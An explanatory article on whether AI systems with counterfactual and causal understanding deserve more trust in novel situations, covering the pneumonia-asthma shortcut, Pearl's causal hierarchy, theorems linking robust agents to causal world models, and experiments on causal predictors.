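# Counterfactual understanding and trust in AI in novel situations

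## The argument and its terms

Counterfactual understanding is the ability to work out what would happen if something were different, for example if a doctor withheld a drug, a shop doubled its prices or a driver had braked a second earlier. In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), it matters chiefly because many researchers and philosophers argue that a system that can explain why things happen and work out what follows when conditions change deserves more trust in unfamiliar cases than one that matches familiar patterns. The argument draws on the philosophy of explanation, the mathematics of cause and effect, and experiments with AI systems. It bears on any decision to let software diagnose patients, drive cars or advise officials in circumstances that nobody has tested.

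### The pneumonia case

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount a project of the mid-1990s that set out to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers trained several kinds of model on the records of past patients, and neural networks came out as the most accurate. On one of two datasets the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived; 0.5 is chance.)

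Another method in the same project learned explicit if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) later recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the project's doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Asthmatics probably also notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of the rule would have removed the treatment that lowered their risk.

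Nobody saw the neural networks make this mistake, but the researchers inferred that the networks had learned the pattern because the rule learner had. They did not use the networks on patients because they could not tell what similar patterns the networks might have learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment that made pregnancy look protective. The project used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same thing about asthma but which the researchers could correct by changing a single weight. The harm was anticipated, and nobody measured how large it would have been. The researchers avoided it because they had a readable model and doctors who knew why asthmatics had survived.

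Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. They trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of them and tested it on the other 4,352. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. None of the 46 features recorded the treatment a patient went on to receive. The researchers caution that although people can read the model, it is still based on correlation, and human experts still have to work out the causes.

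### Novel situations and shortcuts

A novel situation, or off-distribution case, is one that differs from a system's training and testing cases in some way that matters to the right answer. Even an ordinary patient can be one, such as a pneumonia patient with asthma. The project's records contained such patients, and the pattern was true of them, but using the prediction to withhold care would have been new.

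Caruana illustrates this with two users of the same prediction. An insurer setting its prices and reserves is right to count asthma as lowering the risk of death, because hospitals will keep treating asthmatics as before. A doctor deciding on admission would be wrong to do so, because her decision determines whether the patient gets that treatment. The patient and the model are the same in both uses, but only the doctor faces a novel situation. Many such cases arise from a distribution shift, which is a change between training and use in how often things occur or how they depend on each other. If hospitals had begun to send asthmatics home, the link between asthma and survival would have changed and might have reversed.

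In the pneumonia data, asthma worked as a shortcut, meaning a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not produce it, and so can fail when conditions change. Shortcuts are common in systems that handle language. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how BERT, a Google language model, came close to human scores on a reasoning test that required it to choose which of two statements was consistent with an argument. Other researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the correct choice. When they altered the dataset so that these words no longer gave the answer away, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) cites a similar finding for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that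 other researchers had trained to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It did this reliably, but in part by using the actors' names, and swapping in a different actor's name often reversed its classification.

In each example the system scored well on the ordinary test because the test cases contained the same coincidence as the training cases. A shortcut does not hurt performance until the coincidence no longer holds, so people who judge a system by its scores can miss the shortcut.

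### The argument in five steps

Put as a chain, the argument for trusting systems that understand runs as follows.

1. In a novel situation, past success is weak evidence that a system will get the answer right.
2. What carries over to the new case is whatever inside the system produced the past success.
3. If that inner basis reflects what depends on what in the world, the system's judgements will hold when conditions change.
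4. Explaining why things happen, and answering what-if questions correctly, are signs of such a basis.
5. A system that shows these signs will therefore act more safely in novel situations, and people may trust it with more.

Queloz and Beckmann come close to the first half of this argument. They hold that a test score is too coarse a guide to an unusual case, and that only something that persists inside the system can support trust there. They conclude that people who must decide whether to rely on AI need some notion of understanding.

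The steps need different kinds of support, and evidence for one can fail to support the next. The claim that judgements will hold when conditions change is the easiest to treat mathematically. It is usually stated in terms of a causal model, which represents which factors affect which, and how strongly, and can be used to compute the effects of interventions. Such a model helps only as far as it is right about the part of the world that changes. A doctor whose understanding of pneumonia left out intensive care would misjudge asthmatics as badly as the learned rule did. Whether good explanations are a sign of a good causal model is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between people and machines. The final step makes two claims. The first is that sound judgement leads to safe action, which seems to depend on a system's aims as well as on what it can work out. The second is that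 safe action justifies handing over decisions. This requires someone to have grounds to expect safe action across a stated scope, meaning the range of cases and conditions of use for which they claim trust.

### Three levels of question

Much of the argument's precision comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. The pneumonia ward provides an example of each.

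| Level | What one asks | On the pneumonia ward |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What goes with what? | Do patients with asthma die less often than other patients? |
| Intervention | What happens if we change something? | Will this patient survive if we send her home? |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened? | Would the man who died at home have lived if we had admitted him? |

Association concerns P(y | x), the probability of an outcome y among cases where we observe x. Intervention concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets x. The two can differ widely, for example when x is "treated at home" and doctors have sent home only patients who looked well. A counterfactual has the form P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had x been the case, given that x′ and y′ occurred. Pearl's example is the salary Joe would earn had he finished college,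 given that he left after two years and given his current salary.

Information from one level can answer questions at lower levels but not at higher ones. A shop cannot predict from sales records alone what will happen if it doubles a price, because customers may respond differently from how they did when the price rose before. A controlled experiment can answer that question, but it may not answer a counterfactual one, such as how patients who received a drug would have fared without it, because nobody can rerun their illness. Pearl's restriction applies to data taken alone. With added assumptions about which factors influence which, researchers can sometimes infer the effect of an intervention from records of past cases, but the result then depends heavily on those assumptions.

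The scheme is still used. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) reproduces it with a column for machine learning, which places ordinary training on examples at the level of association and multi-armed bandits at the level of intervention. Bandits are algorithms that try out actions and keep track of the payoffs. Their placement implies that a system can learn about interventions by trial, without a causal model, at least for the actions it has tried under the conditions in which it tried them.

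Predicting what will happen under changed conditions requires answering questions about interventions. For the ward, the question was what would happen to asthmatics under a policy that no hospital had followed. Judging blame and harm requires counterfactuals in the strict sense, which compare what happened with what would have happened without the action. Pearl notes that in a civil court, the defendant is at fault if the injury would probably not have occurred but for the defendant's action. Writers on AI often use "counterfactual" loosely for both kinds of question. The plainer term "what-if question" covers both, and the argument about judgement under new conditions mostly needs the interventional kind.

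### Explanation and understanding

The link between explaining and answering what-if questions comes from the philosophy of science, above all from James Woodward's 2003 account, which Buijsman (2022) sets out in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*. To explain why a variable Y has the value y, one states a generalisation that relates changes in some variable X to changes in Y, and adds that X in fact has the value x. Both statements must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must give y when an intervention sets X to x, and the correct, different value of Y for at least one other setting of X. An intervention is a change to X that does not alter the other causes of Y. For example, a good explanation of why a baseball broke a window says that glass of this sort breaks above a certain speed of impact, that the ball was travelling faster than that, and that a slower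 ball would have left the window whole. Buijsman argues that the last clause explains little unless it suggests the general rule. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, because the ball would have dropped short, but hardly anyone would learn from this why the window broke. The asthma rule fails to explain why asthmatics survived because it contains no variable for care, and so cannot be used to work out what happens without it. Woodward's account requires only one correct alternative value, however, so a system could meet it and still be wrong in most of the cases for which someone hopes to trust it. Buijsman accordingly counts an explanation as deeper when its generalisation is more accurate, covers a wider range of cases or uses more abstract variables.

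On the philosopher Alison Hills's account, as Queloz and Beckmann summarise it, understanding why something is so is a form of cognitive control, a set of abilities that express mastery of the relation between a fact and the reasons for it. They connect this with success that survives variation and extends to new cases of the relevant kind. A nurse who understands why asthmatics did well can tell what would probably happen to them in a hospital with no intensive care beds, and if chest pain also looks protective, she might suspect the same explanation. Someone who has only memorised the sentence "because of intensive care" can do neither. This difference matters for machines because a text can meet Woodward's conditions whoever or whatever produced it, while Hills's account requires abilities in the one who understands. Among people, the abilities to explain, to predict and to carry out a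 task tend to go together, so a good explanation is fair evidence of the others, but Queloz and Beckmann doubt that this holds for language models. The argument needs a sense of explanatory understanding that combines the two accounts, a grasp of why something is so that lets its holder answer what-if questions about it.

### Who has made the argument for AI

Pearl made the strongest version of the claim about changed conditions. He wrote that we cannot expect a machine that learned in one environment to perform well in another unless the changes are localised and identified, and he concluded that robustness requires a causal model of the environment. He also wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before. Language models now answer such questions, so the dispute has shifted to how often their answers are right.

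*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2017) contrasts pattern recognition with building models of the world. Its example is the video game Frostbite, in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo. A neural network that learned from the screen and the score played for 924 hours and reached less than a tenth of the performance of a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 96% of the professional's performance, but still after long training. Lake and colleagues put more weight on flexibility. A person who understands the game can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little, whereas the network would need retraining for each new goal and would fail badly if the objects changed colour. They were describing the networks of their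 day and thought future ones might well acquire causal reasoning. Like Pearl, they wrote about what machines can learn and do, and said little about when to trust them.

In the newspaper essay *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, Marcus and Davis (2019) extended the argument to safety. They called for systems that grasp time, space and causality from the start, because "if all you can calculate is statistical correlation, you can't conceptualize harm." A machine with those concepts, they argued, could follow a general instruction not to injure people. This seems plausible as a claim about ability, but it leaves open whether the machine would follow the instruction.

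Mitchell and Krakauer are more guarded. They write that how well machines understand our world matters for how far we can trust them to drive cars or diagnose disease. They describe human understanding as based on causal mental models that support prediction, counterfactual reasoning and explanation. But they also allow that correlations on a vast scale could yield abilities equivalent to human understanding, in which case it might no longer make sense to call those correlations shortcuts.

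The opposing view is that people who rely on a system need not worry much about how it reaches its answers, as long as testing has shown that the answers are reliably right. Queloz and Beckmann reject this view and call its holders "indifferentists". They remark that people act on it more often than they defend it in print.

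## How a causal model guides decisions when conditions change

A system can predict well and still choose badly, because its choices can change the conditions that made its predictions accurate. The pneumonia ward is a simple numerical example. The figures here are fictitious and match the real records only in the direction of the asthma pattern.

### One bed and two patients

Suppose doctors give intensive care to 95% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients. Among patients with asthma, 5% die with intensive care and 25% die without it. Among other patients, 4% die with intensive care and 10% die without it.

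| Invented figures | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get intensive care | 95% | 10% |
| Deaths among those who get it | 5% | 4% |
| Deaths among those who do not | 25% | 10% |
| Deaths overall, as in the records | 6.0% | 9.4% |
| Deaths if nobody got intensive care | 25% | 10% |
| Points of survival gained from a bed | 20 | 6 |

The overall death rate averages the two rates above it, weighted by the shares of patients who did and did not get intensive care. For asthmatics it is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6.0%, and for the others 0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 10% = 9.4%. Asthmatics have the lower death rate in the records, but if neither group got intensive care, they would die two and a half times as often as the others.

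Suppose one bed is left and two patients are waiting, one of whom has asthma. A system that ranks patients by recorded risk gives the bed to the patient without asthma, whose recorded risk is 9.4%, compared with 6.0% for the patient with asthma. The bed lowers that patient's risk of death from 10% to 4%, a gain of 6 points. A system that works out how much the bed would help each patient gives it to the one with asthma, whose risk falls from 25% to 5%, a gain of 20 points. The first system's choice therefore has a regret of 14 points, meaning that it does 14 points worse on average than the best choice available. Over a hundred such choices, that is 14 extra deaths on average. New records from the same ward would still have matched the first system's predictions of 6.0% and 9.4%.

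Anyone who split these records by treatment would find the 25%. But they would have to know that treatment matters, and the records would have to include it. Caruana's records did not include treatment.

The 25% is also uncertain. If the records cover 400 asthmatics, only 20 of them went untreated, and 5 of those died. The standard error of a rate estimated from 20 patients is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 20), or about 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. A sample this small could mislead even a perfect causal reasoner. If the true rate is 25%, there is a chance of about 9% that two or fewer of the 20 would have died. The reasoner would then have estimated the asthmatic's gain from the bed at 5 points or less and given it to the other patient. A reasoner who knows the causal structure knows which rate to estimate, but still needs data to estimate it. Those data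 are scarcest where doctors followed the old policy most consistently. If they had treated every asthmatic, the records would contain no information about untreated ones.

### Computing the effect of an intervention

The general method starts from a causal Bayesian network. This is a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes, which are called its parents. On the ward, asthma (a) affects whether a patient gets intensive care (c), and both affect whether the patient dies (y). The probability of any combination is the product of three factors:

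P(a, c, y) = P(a) × P(c | a) × P(y | a, c)

When somebody sets a variable from outside, its usual causes no longer determine it. Its factor drops out of the product, and the others stay as they were. In general, if an intervention sets the variables X to the values x, then

P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every variable Vᵢ that is not in X,

for any combination of values v that agrees with x, and zero for every other combination. Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. If the hospital closes its intensive care unit, the factor P(c | a) goes and c becomes "no care" for everyone, which leaves P(a) × P(y | a, no care).

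The result differs from the death rate among untreated patients in the records. Suppose the ward had 4,000 patients, of whom 400 had asthma. The untreated patients were 20 asthmatics, of whom 5 died, and 3,240 others, of whom 324 died, a combined death rate of 10.1%. With the unit closed, the rate would be 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 10% = 11.5%. A hospital that planned on 10.1% would expect about 404 deaths and see 460. The 10.1% figure is too low because the records contain hardly any untreated asthmatics, whereas after the closure every asthmatic is untreated.

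A soft intervention replaces a factor instead of removing it. For example, if a shortage meant that half of each group got intensive care, the formula would give a death rate of 15% for asthmatics and 7% for the others, even though the ward never followed that policy.

### Why records alone cannot settle the model

All this depends on the graph being right. In another invented example, 5% of the asthmatics on the same ward are frail in a way that nobody records. Regardless of treatment, 25% of the frail asthmatics die, as do 5% of the others. The doctors keep the frail patients out of intensive care because those patients could not withstand the procedures.

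The records would look the same as before, with 95% of asthmatics treated and 5% of those dead, and 5% untreated and 25% of those dead. But closing the unit would leave the asthmatics' death rate at 6.0%. The last bed would do nothing for an asthmatic, so it should go to the other patient. The same data thus support opposite decisions, depending on which story is true, and more records of the same kind would not show which one is. The hospital could find out by assigning beds to asthmatics at random. The death rates would be 5% with a bed and 25% without one in the first story, and 6% for both groups in the second.

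The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, makes this point general. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises it as saying that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not fully determine the answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals. "Almost all" means that exceptions exist, but a model drawn at random has zero probability of being one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) studies the same hierarchy using topology. An added assumption, such as that no unrecorded frailty exists, can make an answer determinable, but it has to come from outside the records.

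*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a short, fixed description answers every observational question, while the description needed for intervention questions grows with the square of the system's size. Even unlimited observational data do not close this gap. The paper offers this as one reason why training a system only to predict need not make it competent at interventions. The result concerns worst cases, so prediction may still teach a good deal about interventions in more typical ones.

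A similar limit applies to real health records, which reflect both the patient's condition and how the hospital works. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) examines the assumption that the same biological mechanism operates at every hospital, and finds a limit on how far records can separate patients' physiology from the care process. This limit arises even for the purely statistical version of the assumption. If the records cannot determine how outcomes depend on a patient's true state, they also cannot determine what would happen if that state were changed.

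The causal hierarchy theorem does not show that a system needs a causal model to decide well. The theorem concerns answering every question about interventions, but a doctor with one bed needs answers to only a few of them. A learning system might also make good decisions without assumptions about causes, for example because its design happens to favour rules that still work in new conditions.

### Why robust decisions require a causal model

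The good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, establishes that there is an optimal regulator whose action is a fixed function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as taking the same action in every state, so the theorem does not prove that good control requires a model of the system, though it is often cited as proof.

Richens and Everitt (2024), of Google DeepMind, give a much more precise result in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent sees some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a score, called its utility, that depends on the decision and the environment. Its policy is the rule that links what it sees to what it decides. After an intervention changes the environment, the agent is told what changed and must produce a policy for the new conditions without training in them. Their example is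 a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. She cannot learn about the new ward by making random decisions and seeing which patients die, so she has to rely on what she already knows.

Their first theorem covers an ideal agent that follows the best possible policy for each shift in a very large set. For almost all such decision tasks, someone who knows those policies and the utility function can work out the complete causal model of everything that influences the utility, including causal relations between variables the agent never observes.

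The second theorem covers imperfect agents. If the agent's regret never exceeds some small amount δ, an observer can still recover an approximate causal model, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may lack causal links that are too weak to detect, but it contains no false links.

Conversely, the third theorem shows that a correct causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find the best policy under any soft intervention, for any utility function defined on its variables, whether the goal is good or bad. Small errors in the model's probabilities increase regret in proportion to their size. Together, the second and third theorems mean that a robust policy and an approximate causal model carry the same information.

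*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition that an agent keeping its utility high while other things are disturbed must have accounted for how the direct causes of that utility affect it. The same holds for the causes of those causes, and so on for everything upstream.

The proof turns this into a procedure that finds the point at which the best decision flips as conditions change gradually, and uses that point to work out a probability. In the invented ward, say that a patient needs the bed if she would die without it and live with it. If intensive care never kills anyone, 20 asthmatics in 100 need it. Giving one of them the bed gives up the 6 points that the other patient would have gained. Now suppose that a new drug has removed this need in some share of the asthmatics, picked at random, and that nobody can tell which ones.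 If the drug has worked for half of them, the bed saves 10 asthmatics in 100, which is still more than 6. If it has worked for 80%, the bed saves only 4, and the other patient should get it. The best decision flips at 70%, because the remaining 30% of the 20 is 6.

An observer who sees the agent's decision flip at 70%, and who knows that the bed is worth 6 points elsewhere, can calculate how many asthmatics need intensive care (6 / 0.30 = 20) without seeing any patient records. If the agent's regret can be as high as 1 point, the flip could come between 65% and 75%, so the observer would put the number between 17 and 24.

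Richens and Everitt generalise this by mixing the intervention of interest with another under which they know a different decision is best. Expected utility changes linearly with the mixture, so the best decision switches at a single point, which they use to calculate one probability. They then repeat this with other variables held fixed. If the probability of needing the bed differs between setting asthma to "yes" and setting it to "no", asthma is one of the causes of needing the bed. The procedure starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works back through their causes.

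The researchers also tested a version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two possible decisions and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. With simulated agents whose regret could be as high as 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure identified the direction of causation correctly in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the decisions of even fairly suboptimal agents reveal a lot about causal structure. However, these agents were not trained. The researchers calculated the best decision for each environment and had the agent choose at random whenever the worse decision stayed within the regret limit.

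### What the theorems assume

The mathematics applies however the agent was built or trained, which is a large part of its appeal, but it relies on several assumptions about the task and the shifts.

**The agent knows what has changed.** For the claim that robust agents must have learned a causal model, this is harmless. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to an announced change is easier than adapting to an unannounced one, so whatever knowledge the easier task requires, the harder one requires too. For the claim that a causal model is enough, it matters a great deal. A perfect model of the ward gives bad advice if the intensive care unit closed this morning and the system still assumes that it is open. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) deals with unannounced changes by having the planner keep a running estimate both of the state of the world and of which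 set of conditions it is in. (A POMDP is a standard model of decisions in which the agent sees only part of what matters.)

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, ask what an agent must learn when it isn't told which conditions it faces. They prove that if the same situation calls for different actions under two sets of conditions, and the agent does nearly as well as possible under both, its memory must differ between them by the time it reaches that situation. For example, to advise two hospitals well when only one has intensive care, an agent must have learned something that tells them apart before the asthmatic arrives. This requires much less than a causal model, since the memory might contain little more than a label for the hospital where beds are useless. To show that an observer could recover how actions lead to outcomes, Yamin and colleagues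 also have to assume that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of every action for a rich set of additional goals.

The shifts are local interventions, which change one variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for example by fixing it, adding a constant to it or reversing it. The theorems on necessity also use random mixtures of such changes. A new rule to send home only people with asthma is not local because it depends on a second variable, but a causal model can handle it under the third theorem. Some changes fall outside the framework, such as a new kind of variable appearing or a change in which cases get into the data.

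The agent must also do well under every local change to every variable in the environment, which is a very large set of shifts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar idealisation by calling an agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal under any distribution shift. No real system comes close to this. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to still have some causal knowledge, but they do not prove it. A system that has coped with three changes on a ward might therefore know a small part of the causal structure, which may not cover the fourth change.

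The result assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect its environment. The bed example meets this condition because the decision does not change whether the patient needs the bed. Most real work does not meet it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that the result still holds when the agent's actions do change its environment, as when a robot in an industrial plant moves through space and transforms products.

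**The model covers all common causes.** The agent does not have to observe them, and a set of variables that includes them all always exists in principle. But people who want to rely on the third theorem need a model that actually contains them, which is difficult. In the story with frail patients, a model with only asthma, care and death would omit a common cause of treatment and death, and would predict a 25% death rate when the true rate was 6%.

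**The theorems assume that the best decision depends on the conditions.** If a hospital has beds for everyone and intensive care does no harm, "admit everybody" is the best policy however the patients change. A system that follows it is perfectly robust without understanding anything about the patients. The theorems therefore allow robustness without understanding in any task where some safe default works everywhere. People who prefer simple rules and wide safety margins to clever systems are relying on such defaults.

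The phrase "almost all" also allows for rare exceptions. If a variable changes only how widely outcomes vary, not their average, it may never affect the best decision, in which case no observer can learn about it from the agent's choices.

### Agents that pursue many goals

In the 2024 result, the agent's goal stays the same while the world changes, whereas *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the world the same and varies the goal. The agent moves between a finite number of states by taking actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model here is an estimate of these probabilities. The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, sometimes with a choice between alternative sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The agent has a failure rate of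 at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal.

They prove that an observer can extract a world model from such an agent's choices alone. The error in each estimated probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if an action has its effect a quarter of the time, and the agent handles goals of depth 101 with a failure rate of at most 10%, the estimate is within about 6.5 percentage points of the truth. The error shrinks as the goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if its chance of success at very long tasks stays above a fixed fraction of the best possible.

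The proof again uses the point where an agent switches choices, this time between two bets. Suppose an agent will try 100 times to open a door that sometimes sticks. Its first move commits it to betting either that the door will open at most k times or that it will open more than k times. The second bet is better when k is small, but the first becomes better as k grows. If the agent switches bets at around k = 25, the door must open about a quarter of the time.

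Richens and colleagues conclude from the error bound that imperfect agents need not learn about rare transitions. If an event happens once in a thousand attempts, the same agent's estimate could be off by almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the probability itself. This is discouraging for novel situations, where rare events are often the ones that matter. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only pursues goals for its next step need not have learned anything about the probabilities, even if it is the best possible agent for such goals.

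In one experiment, agents were trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the goals got deeper, at the same rate as in the theorem. So the result seems less fragile than its assumptions suggest, at least in an environment this small.

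An agent needs less causal knowledge to do well at new goals than to do well under new conditions. Richens and colleagues show this with two variables that change at the same moment, one of which causes the other. To plan for any goal, the agent only needs to know how likely each combination of their values is after each action, and these probabilities usually don't show which variable is the cause. The agent would need to know which one is the cause if somebody intervened on either variable. A system that can pursue many different goals in one hospital might therefore still fail when conditions there change.

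*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends these results by removing the assumptions that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never randomises. An agent can avoid learning about the world by choosing at random only if its failure rate may be high. If one of two exclusive alternatives would succeed 90% of the time and the other 10%, an agent with a failure rate of at most 10% must choose the better one at least 89% of the time, which reveals its preference. The result for randomising agents requires a failure rate below one half. The paper also shows that goals combining only two alternatives are enough to reveal the agent's world model, so the agent need not be as general as in the original theorem.

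*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects to the assumption that an agent performs nearly optimally everywhere. It argues that real agents know some parts of their world well and others badly, and that nobody may notice a gap until a long plan depends on it. A worst-case guarantee can also be misleading, because one badly understood transition can ruin it without affecting most of what the agent does well. The paper asks instead whether one can certify an agent for specific tasks when its view of the world is incomplete. This seems a more useful question for someone deciding whether to rely on a system, since claims that a system can be trusted normally cover a limited scope.

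### Information in a policy and explanations in words

The theorems behind the statement that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model establish only that the agent's policies, taken across all the shifts or goals, contain enough information for someone else to reconstruct the model. A table listing the right decision for every shift would meet this standard. Richens and colleagues are explicit that they prove the policy encodes a world model, and that they do not show how the agent uses it or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The term "world model" is also used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system, and that even a policy for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

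The theorems also don't cover the ability to put explanations into words, since explanations appear nowhere in their definitions or proofs. The agent that assigns the last bed may have only two outputs, "asthmatic" and "other patient". Its decisions can reflect the fact that 20 in 100 asthmatics need intensive care, although it could never state this or answer a question about it. Nor do the theorems let us conclude anything about a system from its fluent talk about why asthmatics survive. They support only the step from a good causal model to good judgement under changed conditions.

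The theorems are hard to use in practice for deciding which systems to trust. To conclude that a system has a causal model, one must first establish that it does well under a wide range of shifts, which is what was in doubt. The third theorem avoids this circularity by starting from the model, but then someone has to check that the model is accurate and complete.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins accurately but, according to other researchers, has not improved our understanding of how proteins fold. Richens and Everitt cite this example and argue that if a system is capable and robust enough, people can extract a causal model from it and read that model themselves. Their procedure requires someone who can pose each intervention to the agent and who knows its utility function, and they have demonstrated it only on simulated environments with two hidden variables.

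## Do predictors built on causes hold up better in practice?

The theorems concern agents that cope with a vast range of changed conditions. A designer in a hospital or a benefits office usually has only a table of records and has to choose which columns a predictor may use. Causal theory suggests keeping the columns that record causes of the outcome and dropping the others, because a cause should still produce its effect in a new place, while other correlations may not hold there. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this advice on 16 prediction tasks and found that following it generally made predictions worse.

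### Sixteen tasks and three sets of features

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each one, the researchers trained predictors on one population (the old domain) and tested them on another (the new domain).

| Task: predict whether... | Old domain | New domain | Records | Features: causal / arguably causal / all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a person has diabetes | White people | People of other races | 1,444,176 | 4 / 17 / 25 |
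| a worker earns $56,000 or more | Eight US regions | New England | 1,664,500 | 4 / 15 / 23 |
| a person voted for president | US outside the South | The South | 8,280 | 8 / 36 / 54 |
| a person on a low income has public health insurance | People without a disability | People with a disability | 5,916,565 | 8 / 16 / 19 |
| an intensive care patient dies in hospital | Other insurance | Medicare | 23,944 | 5 / 1,445 / 7,491 |
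| a student gets the next answer right | About 700 schools | 10 schools | 2,667,776 | 9 / 13 / 15 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They labelled a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The arguably causal set adds features that may both affect the outcome and be affected by it, and features whose effect on the outcome is plausible but uncertain. For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people often change how they eat after a diagnosis. High blood pressure is anti-causal, meaning that diabetes helps to cause it.

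For each set of features, the researchers tried at least 12 learning methods with 50 settings each. They picked the best models by accuracy on records from the old domain held back from training, without using the new domain. The main results required training about 42,000 models.

### What happened in the new domains

In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used every feature had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the old and the new domain. Predictors that used the arguably causal features also did at least as well as those that used only the narrow causal set in every task. In 7 of the 16 tasks, predictors restricted to causal features did little more than give the more common answer every time.

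In seven tasks, predictors that used all features had a significantly smaller drop in accuracy on moving to a new domain than predictors that used only causal features. The causal predictors had the smaller drop only for hospital deaths, where their accuracy changed little because they gave the more common answer for every patient. These results weaken the case for accepting lower accuracy from causal predictors in exchange for a smaller drop in new domains.

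Nastl and Hardt identified anti-causal features in five tasks. Used alone, these features predicted no better than giving the same answer every time in the old domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. Surprisingly, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

The paper shows its accuracies mainly in plots. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) reran eight of the tasks with the same feature sets and published the averages. In the table below, XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many small decision trees, and Group DRO trains a predictor to reduce its error on the group where that error is highest.

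| Average accuracy, old domain → new domain | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2% → 69.9% | 84.8% → 76.7% | 85.2% → 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 80.5% → 69.7% | 81.9% → 73.8% | 83.6% → 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.9% → 69.6% | 83.8% → 73.5% | 78.4% → 72.3% |

With XGBoost, the causal predictors lost 11.3 points and those with all features lost 8.2. The neural network and Group DRO did slightly better in the new domain with the arguably causal features than with all of them. These figures are averages over five random settings without tuning, so a gap of a point or less means little. The narrow causal set did worst in the new domain with all three methods. The evidence against using the narrow set is therefore much stronger than the evidence for including features with no plausible causal role.

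### How this fits with the theorems

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the mathematics. The usual guarantee for causal predictors compares errors as follows:

E_new[ loss(Y, f_causal(X)) ] ≤ min_θ sup_Q E_Q[ loss(Y, f_θ(X)) ]

The left side is the causal predictor's average error in the new domain. The right side is the smallest error that any predictor can guarantee under the worst possible intervention Q on the features. The guarantee holds only if the features include every direct cause of the outcome and the process producing the outcome stays the same. Even then, another predictor may do much better in a new domain that is far from the worst case.

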